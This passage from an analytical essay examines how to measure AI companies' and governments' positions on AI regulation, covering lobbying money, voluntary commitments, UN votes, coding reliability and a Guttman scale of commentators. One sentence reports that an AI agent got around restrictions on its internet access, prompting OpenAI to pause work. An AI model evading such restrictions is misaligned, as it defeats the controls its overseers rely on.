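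The separation is not complete. Transformer reports that Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs its sister organisation Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid, and Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman.

Entering the $25 million as OpenAI's act would be wrong, but omitting it would let any company keep such payments off its record by having its leaders make them. It is better to record the company, its executives and its staff separately. At OpenAI they differ, since some employees funded an opponent of the group that the president had funded.

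A donor's views can also differ from those of the group that spends the money. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. The group had spent millions in a Democratic congressional primary opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. It then endorsed the act, which OpenAI also supports. Many of the group's advertisements discuss immigration or the economy without mentioning AI, so they are even less useful for identifying its views on the technology.

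The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores, who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 6 November the total for all AI-focused super PACs had reached $72.3 million. Gage reports that groups in favour of more safeguards accounted for $44.4 million of that, so most of the money was not against regulation.

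Anthropic gave its $40 million as a company, in two equal gifts in February and July. Anthropic (2026) specifies that the money is for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. Gage nonetheless lists it among the funds behind the Public First network, which is arguably fair because a restricted gift can free other money for campaigns. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes Public First Action as tied to two super PACs, one for each party. On the day of the first gift, the non-profit announced advertisements praising the child-safety work of Marsha Blackburn, a senator running for governor of Tennessee. Such advertisements are hard to classify as either education or campaigning.

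Anthropic's goals for the money are clearer. It asks for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models, all of which would apply to its own products. It also asks for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Critics who accuse Anthropic of using regulation to hinder competitors therefore have a stronger case on export controls than on testing rules, unless smaller American rivals would find the tests harder to afford.

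### Voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

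The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst at protecting unreleased model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the 16 companies earned no points.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did. A company with excellent security might also withhold the details to keep them from thieves, and some signatories mainly use other developers' models and had few weights to protect. A high score does not show that a company did anything it would not have done without the promise. OpenAI's score is decent evidence that it documents its safety work, but not that it wants the law to require that work.

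Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for what its models could do. It made this unilateral promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and weakened it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Twelve days before the new version took effect, the company had announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, to promote rules for the whole industry.

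### Pauses and a refusal

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. On 18 August, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause further training and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

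Delays like these set a company in a race back far more than a speech does. But each pause followed a failure in OpenAI's own systems, and any company with a faulty product has reasons to stop selling it, including lawsuits and embarrassment. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will delay when it can't control its models, but little evidence of whether it would slow down to give governments time to write rules. A pause without a recent accident might be better evidence of that. Lehane's promise that OpenAI will slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard is also about OpenAI's own failures.

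Meta's actions are easier to match with its statements. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta remained subject to the Act and gave up the lighter paperwork that the Commission had offered signatories.

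Meta's announced $65 million for state elections is consistent with this, assuming the money supports candidates who want lighter rules. But Meta was among the first companies to make the 2023 commitments to the White House, so it does not object to every voluntary promise. The EU code was different because it showed a regulator with legal powers what compliance looked like.

### Washington and Beijing

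Donald Trump's administration rejected global governance at the UN, and in September 2026 Trump also rejected executives' calls to limit AI, as The New York Times reported. About two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

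A president who opposed binding rules could sign the Accord without changing his mind, because it leaves the companies to carry out the controls and requires almost nothing of the government. He might also hope to make a law seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be specific, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. The auditor could provide that checking, but only if the public can see its findings.

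The government has also taken more coercive action. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), it briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and the military labelled the company a security risk. It has also restricted foreign access to advanced American chips, at a cost to the companies that sell or rent them. In practice, then, the administration resists general rules that would limit what it and the industry can do, but will use state power against particular companies and countries.

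The Chinese government's actions also differ from its statements. It praises open-source cooperation and every country's right to choose its AI products, but the export licences that its Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 could keep the weights of the best Chinese models in China. If the ministry refused many licences, Chinese developers would lose foreign users and the government would lose goodwill in the developing countries whose support it seeks.

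The rules are still only a draft, however, and their purpose is unclear. The ministry may want to stop dangerous models from spreading, keep an advantage for Chinese industry, or have something to trade for American chips. Its licensing decisions would help distinguish these motives. If it refused licenses only for models with strong hacking abilities, that would suggest a concern with security. If it relaxed its rules as soon as Washington relaxed its own, bargaining would be the better explanation.

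### When an act does not reveal a wish

An AI company may sincerely want a slowdown while it continues to build more powerful models, because its choice depends on the options it has. Critics often argue that such a company can't be sincere, which ignores those options. For example, two laboratories might rate three outcomes from 0 to 10.

| | Everyone pauses | Everyone races | It pauses and the others race |
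|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that wants rules | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory that only says so | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Without a rule, both laboratories race, because each prefers 4 points to 1. Both may give the same speech in favour of regulation. Their interests diverge when a binding rule has a real chance of passing. The laboratory that wants rules would gain 4 points from it and should be willing to pay for a campaign to support it. The other would lose 2 points and has a reason to pay lobbyists to weaken or block it.

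Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits the first row, since it spent money supporting rules for everyone while declining to stop alone. That doesn't prove it was sincere, because a company could make the same choices if it expected the rules to hurt competitors more, or if it thought they would never pass and wanted credit for trying.

The constraint can also become an excuse for anything, because a company can always claim that it would stop if the others did. Some kinds of evidence would make the claim more believable:

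- The company supports a particular bill while the result is still in doubt, including the clauses that would cost it most.
- Its private lobbying matches its public statements.
- It accepts measures that hardly slow it down, such as the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, before a law requires them.
- It promises to stop under conditions that outsiders can observe, for example when named competitors stop.
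- It keeps the same position after moving from behind its competitors to ahead of them, or the reverse.

OpenAI's dealings with European officials in 2022 count against it on private lobbying, though they are now four years old. A better test is under way in Congress, where Lehane says serious safety proposals are taking shape. OpenAI's September call for mandatory rules was probably sincere if its lobbyists ask senators to keep the requirement for independent assessment when others want to remove it, and probably insincere if they ask for exceptions that cover OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's revised pledge does poorly on observable conditions, because "a significant lead" is vague and the company can judge for itself whether it has one.

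Even a large gap between a company's words and acts may come from internal disagreement rather than deceit. Its lobbyists, researchers and president may each get their way at different times. OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield until its employees complained, then backed a bill with the opposite aim. A single score for OpenAI's position on regulation in 2026 would be an average that matched neither position, so any record of a company's stance needs a date for each entry.

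## Coding governments' positions from documents, votes and signatures

Governments leave a fuller public record than companies do. They publish AI strategies, speak and vote at the United Nations, sign declarations and pass laws. Coding uses written rules to turn this material into comparable scores, so anyone who disputes a score can look up the rule and the passage it is based on.

### Sources, units and a codebook

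A researcher who wants to classify governments by how much outside authority over their AI rules they would accept first chooses her sources and decides who speaks for each government. A president's speech and a ministry's strategy may conflict, so she has to decide in advance whether to use one or both.

Next she defines the unit, the piece of text that gets one code. Coding a whole strategy at once is quick, but many strategies support international standards on one page and national independence on another. Coding by sentence captures both. Governments that write more then get more codes, so she has to compare the share of sentences with each code rather than the number.

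The codebook gives a rule and an example for each code. A short one might look like this:

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Rejects a role for international bodies in governing AI | Michael Kratsios's speech to the Security Council in 2025 |
| 0 | Discusses international rules without taking a side | A summary of other countries' proposals |
| 1 | Supports cooperation or shared standards but accepts no obligation | Narendra Modi's call in Paris for collective efforts on standards |
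| 2 | Accepts binding rules that the government could veto | A pledge to join a treaty that members can change only by unanimity |
| 3 | Accepts binding decisions even after losing the vote | An EU government's acceptance of the AI Act |

The last example exposes a flaw in the codebook. The rule has to name the body, or France's acceptance of EU law will make France look ready to obey a world AI agency. Coders usually find such flaws by testing a draft on a few documents, then revise it. The researcher also needs to treat silence as missing data. If she enters it as 0, a small country whose diplomats have never addressed the question will look like a moderate.

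### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people then code the same passages separately. The percentage on which they agree is a flattering measure, because they would agree on some passages by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders sort 50 statements into "supports international rules" and "does not", and agree on 40, or 80 per cent. If each chooses "supports" half the time, chance alone would produce agreement on half the statements (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). So

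*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6*

The coders achieved 60 per cent of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. With only fifty statements, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 82 per cent, a range that includes both poor and very good coding.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between coders, is most useful when one code dominates. Most passages in a diplomatic speech, for example, take no position on binding rules. If two coders each code 90 per cent of passages as "no position", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Agreement on 45 of 50 passages then gives a kappa of only 0.44, because the coders disagree about the few passages that do take a position, which are the ones that matter.

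A low kappa usually means that the codebook is vague, but coders can reach a high kappa with codes that are wrong. If both coders count every mention of the UN as support for global rules, they will agree almost perfectly and still misclassify many governments.

### National strategies

Azin and Zandhessami followed most of this procedure in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025). They took national AI strategies from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and looked for 12 objectives. Eight came from earlier research and four from a first reading of some of the documents. Two coders worked independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for identifying objectives, methods and policy tools, and 0.72 for judging how closely a strategy linked them. A third researcher settled the hard cases.

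In Azin and Zandhessami's sample, 95 per cent of the strategies had economic competitiveness as an objective, 85 per cent had ethical or responsible AI, 65 per cent had international collaboration and 45 per cent had national security. They describe the sample as 15 to 20 strategies, but their table lists 20 countries and all these percentages are multiples of five, so there were probably 20 strategies, of which 13 included collaboration and nine included security. If so, at least two included both, which is a problem for treating collaboration and security as opposite ends of a single scale.

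These figures show only whether a strategy includes an objective, which is much less specific than a stance. "International collaboration" can mean exchanging doctoral students or signing a binding treaty. Only 55 per cent of the strategies listed international agreements as a planned policy tool, so at least two governments wanted collaboration without planning any agreement. Azin and Zandhessami also scored how much detail supported each objective, and found that many strategies endorsed ethical AI but said little about how to achieve it. They chose countries for variety, so the percentages describe only these 20, not the more than 60 that had published strategies by 2025.

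The larger problem for placing governments is that the documents are old. They were collected in January 2025, yet none in the table is later than September 2021. The party behind the United Kingdom's 2021 strategy lost power in July 2024. Brazil's entry is the April 2021 strategy of Jair Bolsonaro's government, although his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had published his own plan by 2024. Canada's entry dates from March 2017, when hardly any government had a position on frontier AI. Because a strategy stays on a ministry's website until somebody replaces it, coders could give each document an end date, normally the day its government leaves office, and extend it only if the next government adopts the text.

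The author of a national strategy is also not always obvious. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compared 14 national strategies. The mathematician Cédric Villani and a team commissioned by the prime minister wrote France's, a state think tank wrote India's, and a council outside the ministries wrote Canada's. Tjondronegoro used 2021 texts for India and Canada, whereas Azin and Zandhessami used a 2018 text for India and a 2017 text for Canada. Two careful studies can therefore disagree about a country because they coded different documents.

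### Speeches

Speeches are more recent and far more numerous than strategies. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło marked passages in 794 Chinese speeches at the UN with seven thematic codes, which they applied 8,451 times in all. The AI code accounted for 322 of these, or 3.8 per cent. They then counted how often the AI code fell on the same passage as another code. Development made up 40 per cent of these overlaps, from which they concluded that China presents AI mainly as a matter of development.

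That share needs a baseline, because Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject. The table compares each theme's share of AI's overlaps with its share of all non-AI codes, calculated from their counts.

| Theme | Share of non-AI codes | Share of overlaps with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 34% | 40% |
| Society | 24% | 9% |
| Security | 24% | 13% |
| Governance | 8% | 29% |
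| Economy | 8% | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 3% | 2% |

In China's speeches, development is only slightly more prominent around AI than elsewhere, while governance is nearly four times as prominent and security about half as prominent. The speeches about AI are distinctive for how much they concern rule-making, which the largest number alone doesn't show.

However, the codes identify topics, not positions. A passage that welcomed a UN regulator and one that denounced it would both count as "AI and governance". Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło base their view of what China wants on reading and quoting the speeches, and the counts can't confirm it. They report no kappa, and they give the number of passages about hegemony and the West as 196 in the text but 232 in a table. Since they studied only China, their data can't show whether it talks about governance more than India or Germany does.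 That comparison would require applying the same codebook to Indian and German speeches.

### Votes, sponsors and consensus

A vote needs no interpretation to record, which makes it attractive as data. Natorski lists three recorded votes on AI in the UN General Assembly up to the end of 2024:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
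| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |

Turning votes into scores requires interpretation. Natorski describes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus as consistent opponents of the UN's three AI resolutions, but only Russia voted against all of them. Iran abstained every time, so whether it counts as an opponent depends on whether an abstention is scored as half a no or as no opinion.

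In the second vote on autonomous weapons, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained, as did China, India and Iran. The six European countries lie on or near Russia's western border and may have wanted to remain free to use such weapons in case of war. Five of them belong to the EU and have accepted its AI Act, the most demanding supranational AI law. A score based on that vote alone would nonetheless give Estonia and Iran the same position. All three resolutions concern weapons, so the votes on them are mainly evidence about military AI.

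The UN General Assembly adopted its two best-known resolutions of 2024 on civilian AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China, without a vote, so the sponsors are more informative about governments' positions. European and other rich countries, with a few from Africa and Asia, were the first to sponsor the American text, while developing countries were the first to sponsor the Chinese one. Many others later added their names to both, which hides this division in the final lists. A dataset of sponsors should therefore record when each country joined.

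Consensus can also hide open hostility. All UNESCO members agreed to its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, although Iran and Russia had persistently tried to obstruct the negotiations. In September 2024, six governments, including Russia's and Iran's, tried at the last minute to stop the Pact for the Future, which includes the UN's Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote. Records of negotiations would help, but governments can keep them secret. According to Natorski, the most sensitive talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty were held in private at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions made public.

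*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) records which of four international agreements each of six Gulf monarchies has joined, and counts consensus as participation. All six have a tick for the UNESCO recommendation and for the General Assembly in 2024, and a cross for the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe treaty. The ticks follow almost automatically from membership of UNESCO and the UN. None of the six belongs to the OECD or the Council of Europe, but non-members can join both agreements, and nine had joined the OECD's principles by 2024, so staying out is weak evidence of reluctance. Because the entries are the same for all six countries, they can't show how the countries' positions differ.

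### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So the American delegation was willing to oppose a text alone that day, but it did not break the consensus on the panel.

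On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, whom the Secretary-General had recommended from more than 2,600 candidates. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that it objected to the panel's creation, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the complaint as one of overreach. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China.

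The vote directly measures only whether a government would let these 40 people start work. A yes is very weak evidence of a government's wider position, because the 117 that agreed include some that want binding global rules and some that want the UN to stay out of their affairs, and both can accept a panel that may not recommend policy. The American no is more informative, because the United States broke with close allies and had made a deliberate effort to have every country's vote recorded. Even so, an official who thinks AI is harmless and one who fears extinction but distrusts the UN could both have cast it. Ukraine's abstention might reflect a view of the panel, of particular members or of something unrelated to AI.

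Another 72 of the 193 member states have no recorded vote, and coding them all as neutral would be a guess. Some delegations may have been absent, and others may have avoided taking sides. Some may not have been allowed to vote, because Article 19 of the UN Charter suspends the votes of members that are far behind on their dues. The title of the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members, Notes Article 19 Arrears* indicates that the Assembly took note of such arrears at the same meeting.

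The United States probably already opposed the panel in August 2025, although the consensus decision did not show it. The White House's AI Action Plan had criticised international bodies in July, and Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council in September. A dataset made only of votes would instead show American policy turning against the panel between August and February.

### Two refusals in Paris

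More than 60 countries endorsed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, so they have the same entry in a table of signatures.

Britain and the United States publicly explained their refusals differently. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The American explanation came less directly, in a summit speech by Vice-President JD Vance, who warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Read literally, Britain objected that the text did too little and the United States objected that governments were doing too much, so a scale of support for international rules would place the two refusals on opposite sides of the countries that signed.

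Natorski, relying on a press report, attributes both the American and the British refusal to the references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. That reason fits the American government better than the British one, which signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit. The British government may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, although it denied this. A coder can't settle the question and shouldn't reduce it to one number. It is safer to record the refusal and the stated reason in separate columns, and to leave the placement open until there is more evidence.

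Coders also have to record the date of each signature. Between 2019 and 2024 the United States backed the OECD's principles, its own UN resolution and, according to CSIS, the G20's AI principles, the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe treaty. An average over the whole period would make the United States look like one of the countries most willing to join international AI initiatives.

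How a government is coded can depend on when the data were collected. A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 had 47 endorsements that year and 58 by the end of 2024, so a dataset still using the 2023 list at that point would code 11 endorsers as non-endorsers. For China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the difficulty is that about 40 states took part in its workshops but nobody published the full list.

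### Domestic law

Laws usually demand more of a government than these other sources, because it has to win political support to pass them and spend money to enforce them. They are good evidence of what a government will impose at home but poor evidence of what it would accept from abroad. China, for example, regulates AI closely while insisting on respect for national policies.

Even for domestic laws, the text is only part of the evidence. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, interviewed 24 experts while designing a tool to score AI policies. Several warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement over many years, and one suggested adding an enforcement item to every part of the scoring scheme. Legislators also copy from one another. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University traced shared wording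 through 1,804 American bills. Two legislatures with nearly identical texts may therefore have used the same template without having the same priorities.

### Scaling texts by counting words

Reading 800 speeches takes months, so political scientists have developed ways to place texts on a scale by computer. In Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced in 2003, a researcher chooses reference texts and assigns each a position. Suppose a speech against global rules gets 0 and one in favour gets 10. If "sovereignty" makes up three words in every thousand of the first speech and one in every thousand of the second, the word is given a 75 per cent chance of coming from the first and a 25 per cent chance of coming from the second. Its score is therefore 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. A new text's score is the average score of all the words it shares with the reference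 texts.

Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the expected number of times word *j* appears in text *i* is

*exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)*

where α allows for the length of the text, ψ for how common the word is, β for how strongly the word separates the texts, and θ is the text's position. The computer finds the values that best fit the counts. The researcher then has to work out what the resulting line means, and it may not be what she was looking for. With strategies from 2017 to 2024, the line might simply run from old vocabulary to new.

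Both methods ignore word order, so they treat "we reject global governance" and "we support global governance" as almost the same. The word "sovereignty" is especially misleading because American and Chinese diplomats use it to support opposite positions on the UN. Strategies also share a style. Tjondronegoro cites a study of 14 policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four countries described AI in similar terms, as inevitable and disruptive, although their aims differed.

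Translation adds noise to word counts, because one translator may write "oversight" where another writes "control". Albous and colleagues looked for distinctive words in the six Gulf strategies with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but appear in few others. They had the Arabic texts professionally translated and then translated back as a check, a sensible precaution that does not remove this problem. About 17 per cent of the material was in images, which software converted into text with an estimated error rate below 5 per cent.

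### Scaling texts with language models

Carvão and colleagues tried to capture meaning more closely with a tool that scores a policy on five attributes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. The tool divides the text into overlapping blocks of 200 words and uses a language model to convert each block into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The tool also converts 31 written criteria into embeddings, compares every block with every criterion and keeps the best match. It then weights the results and converts them into scores from 0 to 100.

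Carvão and colleagues developed the tool on 91 policies, 73 of which scored highest on the attribute they had been filed under. The same policies had helped to shape the criteria, so this result is weaker evidence of the tool's accuracy than it seems. Scores on different attributes were also close. The 20 policies filed under safety and security averaged 53.3 on that attribute and 54.7 on national security. The researchers also applied the tool to 883 further American documents. It assigned roughly the same proportions to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy as two commercial language models did, but differed from them over which documents belonged to safety and which to national security.

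The tool has two more basic limits for classifying governments' international positions. Carvão and colleagues had earlier identified international collaboration as one of ten attributes, but left it out to keep the project manageable. The scores also measure how much a text concerns a subject, not whether the text promotes or restricts it, so a law banning chip exports could get the same score as one freeing them.

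Commercial chatbots can be asked directly what a text supports, but the evidence suggests that their answers are inconsistent. Carvão and colleagues gave six leading models the same instructions and criteria. For the AI provisions of an American defence bill, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored national security at 38.75 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro scored it at 71.3. The chatbots also tended to give a text's main theme a high score and its other themes little weight. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini and Grok 4.1 both scored antitrust at 100, but scored industrial policy at 2.5 and 0 respectively. The researchers' own tool scored antitrust at 50.3 and industrial policy at 39.2.

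This comparison shows that the models disagree, but not which of them is right, because there were no human scores to check them against. All six models now have newer successors. The researchers also used only one prompt, and different wording might have produced closer agreement. A researcher can test a model as she would a human coder, by having two people code a few hundred passages, checking their kappa, and then treating the model as a third coder. If it agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other, it can code the rest. She would have to repeat the check for each language and each new model.

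### Combining and validating the scores

After coding every item, the researcher has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a government's speeches score 2 on the codebook above and its refusal to sign a declaration scores −1. With equal weights, its position is 0.5, mildly in favour of international rules. If the refusal counts three times as much because it had greater consequences for the government, the position is (2 − 3) / 4, or −0.25, mildly against. Since neither set of weights is wrong, the researcher should publish the separate scores and check whether other reasonable weights would change the order of the countries.

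Validation means testing the scores against evidence that wasn't used to produce them, for example by holding back an event and checking whether the scores predict it. A good measure of support for UN governance, based on material up to the end of 2025, should have placed the United States well below its allies before the vote on the Scientific Panel. A measure based on speeches and the AI Action Plan would have done so, but one based on the UN's consensus resolutions would not.

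The panel vote is an easy test, though, because a forecast that every country would vote yes would have been right for 117 of 121. Signatures on the Shanghai agreement of July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization would be harder to predict. Only 29 countries signed it, so it separated many governments that had voted together in February.

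## Actors that a single spectrum misplaces

If everyone's views on AI fell along one line, their answers to a set of yes-or-no questions would nest, as answers about height do. Anyone over 190 centimetres tall is also over 170 and over 150, so you can work out all of a person's answers from the number of yeses. Researchers call such a set of questions a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who developed the idea in the 1940s.

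A line from accelerationist to doomer implies an order of this kind. Fear of catastrophe comes first, because the fear is supposed to be the reason people want restraint. The measures follow, and whoever accepts the strongest should accept all the weaker ones. Five questions make a simple test:

1. Is a large-scale AI catastrophe one of the actor's leading concerns?
2. Should governments bind AI firms by law?
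3. Should the development of frontier AI slow down?
4. Should the law restrict open release of the most capable models?
5. Should some of the binding rules be international?

### Eight actors and forty answers

The table applies the questions to eight actors, counting Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as one. A question mark means the answer is a best guess because the actor has been ambiguous, conditional or silent. The last column gives the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the row to nest, meaning that all its yeses come before all its noes.

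| | Catastrophe | Bind firms | Slow down | Restrict open release | International rules | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | 0 |
| Hendrycks | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No? | 0 |
| Bannon | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | 0 |
| Buterin | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes? | 1 |
| Gebru | No | Yes | Yes? | No? | No? | 1 |
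| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | Yes | No | No | No? | 1 |
| LeCun | No | No? | No | No | No? | 0 |

The answers rest on these statements:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* in March 2023 for a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, backed by multinational agreements. A halt would leave nobody with a new frontier model to publish.
- Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and for binding national law in November. In July, according to Quartz (2026), he wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, but has not clearly asked for binding international rules.
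- Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction, and its political arm co-sponsored California's 2024 safety bill. His 2025 strategy would keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, which is hard to combine with publishing weights. It relies on deterrence, which might slow a race and doesn't need a treaty.
- Steve Bannon signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and in September 2026 he demanded restrictions on AI at home and an embargo on China. An embargo would be hard to combine with American models that anyone can download.
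- Vitalik Buterin described AI as uniquely dangerous in November 2023. In January 2025 he proposed legal liability, with an international pause on industrial chips as a fallback, while still wanting AI spread widely.
- Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter in March 2023 by rejecting its talk of powerful digital minds and asking for regulation that enforces transparency. They also denied that the race to build larger systems was inevitable.
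- Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licences and bans on open models in April 2025, but supported reporting duties and more international cooperation.
- Yann LeCun opposed the proposed pause in April 2023, and that October he called regulation of AI research counterproductive and signed a letter in favour of openness. He has been more willing to see governments regulate products.

Three answers break the nesting, so the share of answers that a single line reproduces is

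*reproducibility = 1 − errors / (actors × questions) = 1 − 3/40 = 0.925*

By convention, a score of 0.90 is good enough for a scale, so the single spectrum passes, but 14 of the 40 answers are best guesses. The score could be as high as 0.95, with two errors, if all 14 fitted the spectrum, or as low as 0.75, with ten errors, if they all went against it.

The threshold is also easy to approach with so few questions. Five answers chosen by coin flip need only 1.125 changes on average to fit the nested pattern, so eight actors who answered at random would score about 0.78. The range of scores therefore runs from slightly worse than chance to quite a good scale. The table is only an illustration. Its actors are well known and were picked partly because they are hard to place, so the score can't be generalised to everyone in the debate.

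Guttman's method normally puts the question with the most yeses first, which here is the one about binding firms, not the one about fearing catastrophe. That order removes the error for Narayanan and Kapoor and raises the score to 0.95. But the line then runs from less to more restraint, not from accelerationist to doomer, and people on it can want regulation without fearing a catastrophe.

A row can also nest perfectly and still describe an actor badly. Amodei, Hendrycks and Bannon have identical answers, although Amodei runs a company that builds frontier AI and Bannon wants to prohibit superintelligence.

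### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Similarly, when astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance in early 2025 of hitting the Earth in 2032, better measurements could settle whether it would. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance.

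They doubt the catastrophe partly because organisations usually test a technology on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

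Narayanan and Kapoor's policy follows from a dilemma. Containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, with few developers and close supervision. But they worry more about people using AI for their own ends, through crime, attacks on democracy or ordinary exploitation, and central control would give some of those people more power. A compromise could therefore make both sets of risks worse.

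"AI as Normal Technology" rejects non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. Such limits would also leave society dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could be exploited widely, just as worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

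Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. Many resilience measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. Others, including open models and competition among regulators, would make a superintelligence harder to control. The two would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

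A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds a comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI has no equally good physical bottleneck, and open models are only months behind closed ones. The essay argues that if restrictions delay attackers by only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets. It accepts that testing before release could help create this delay. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

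Their argument is not against regulation as such. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They also suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which few accelerationists would welcome.

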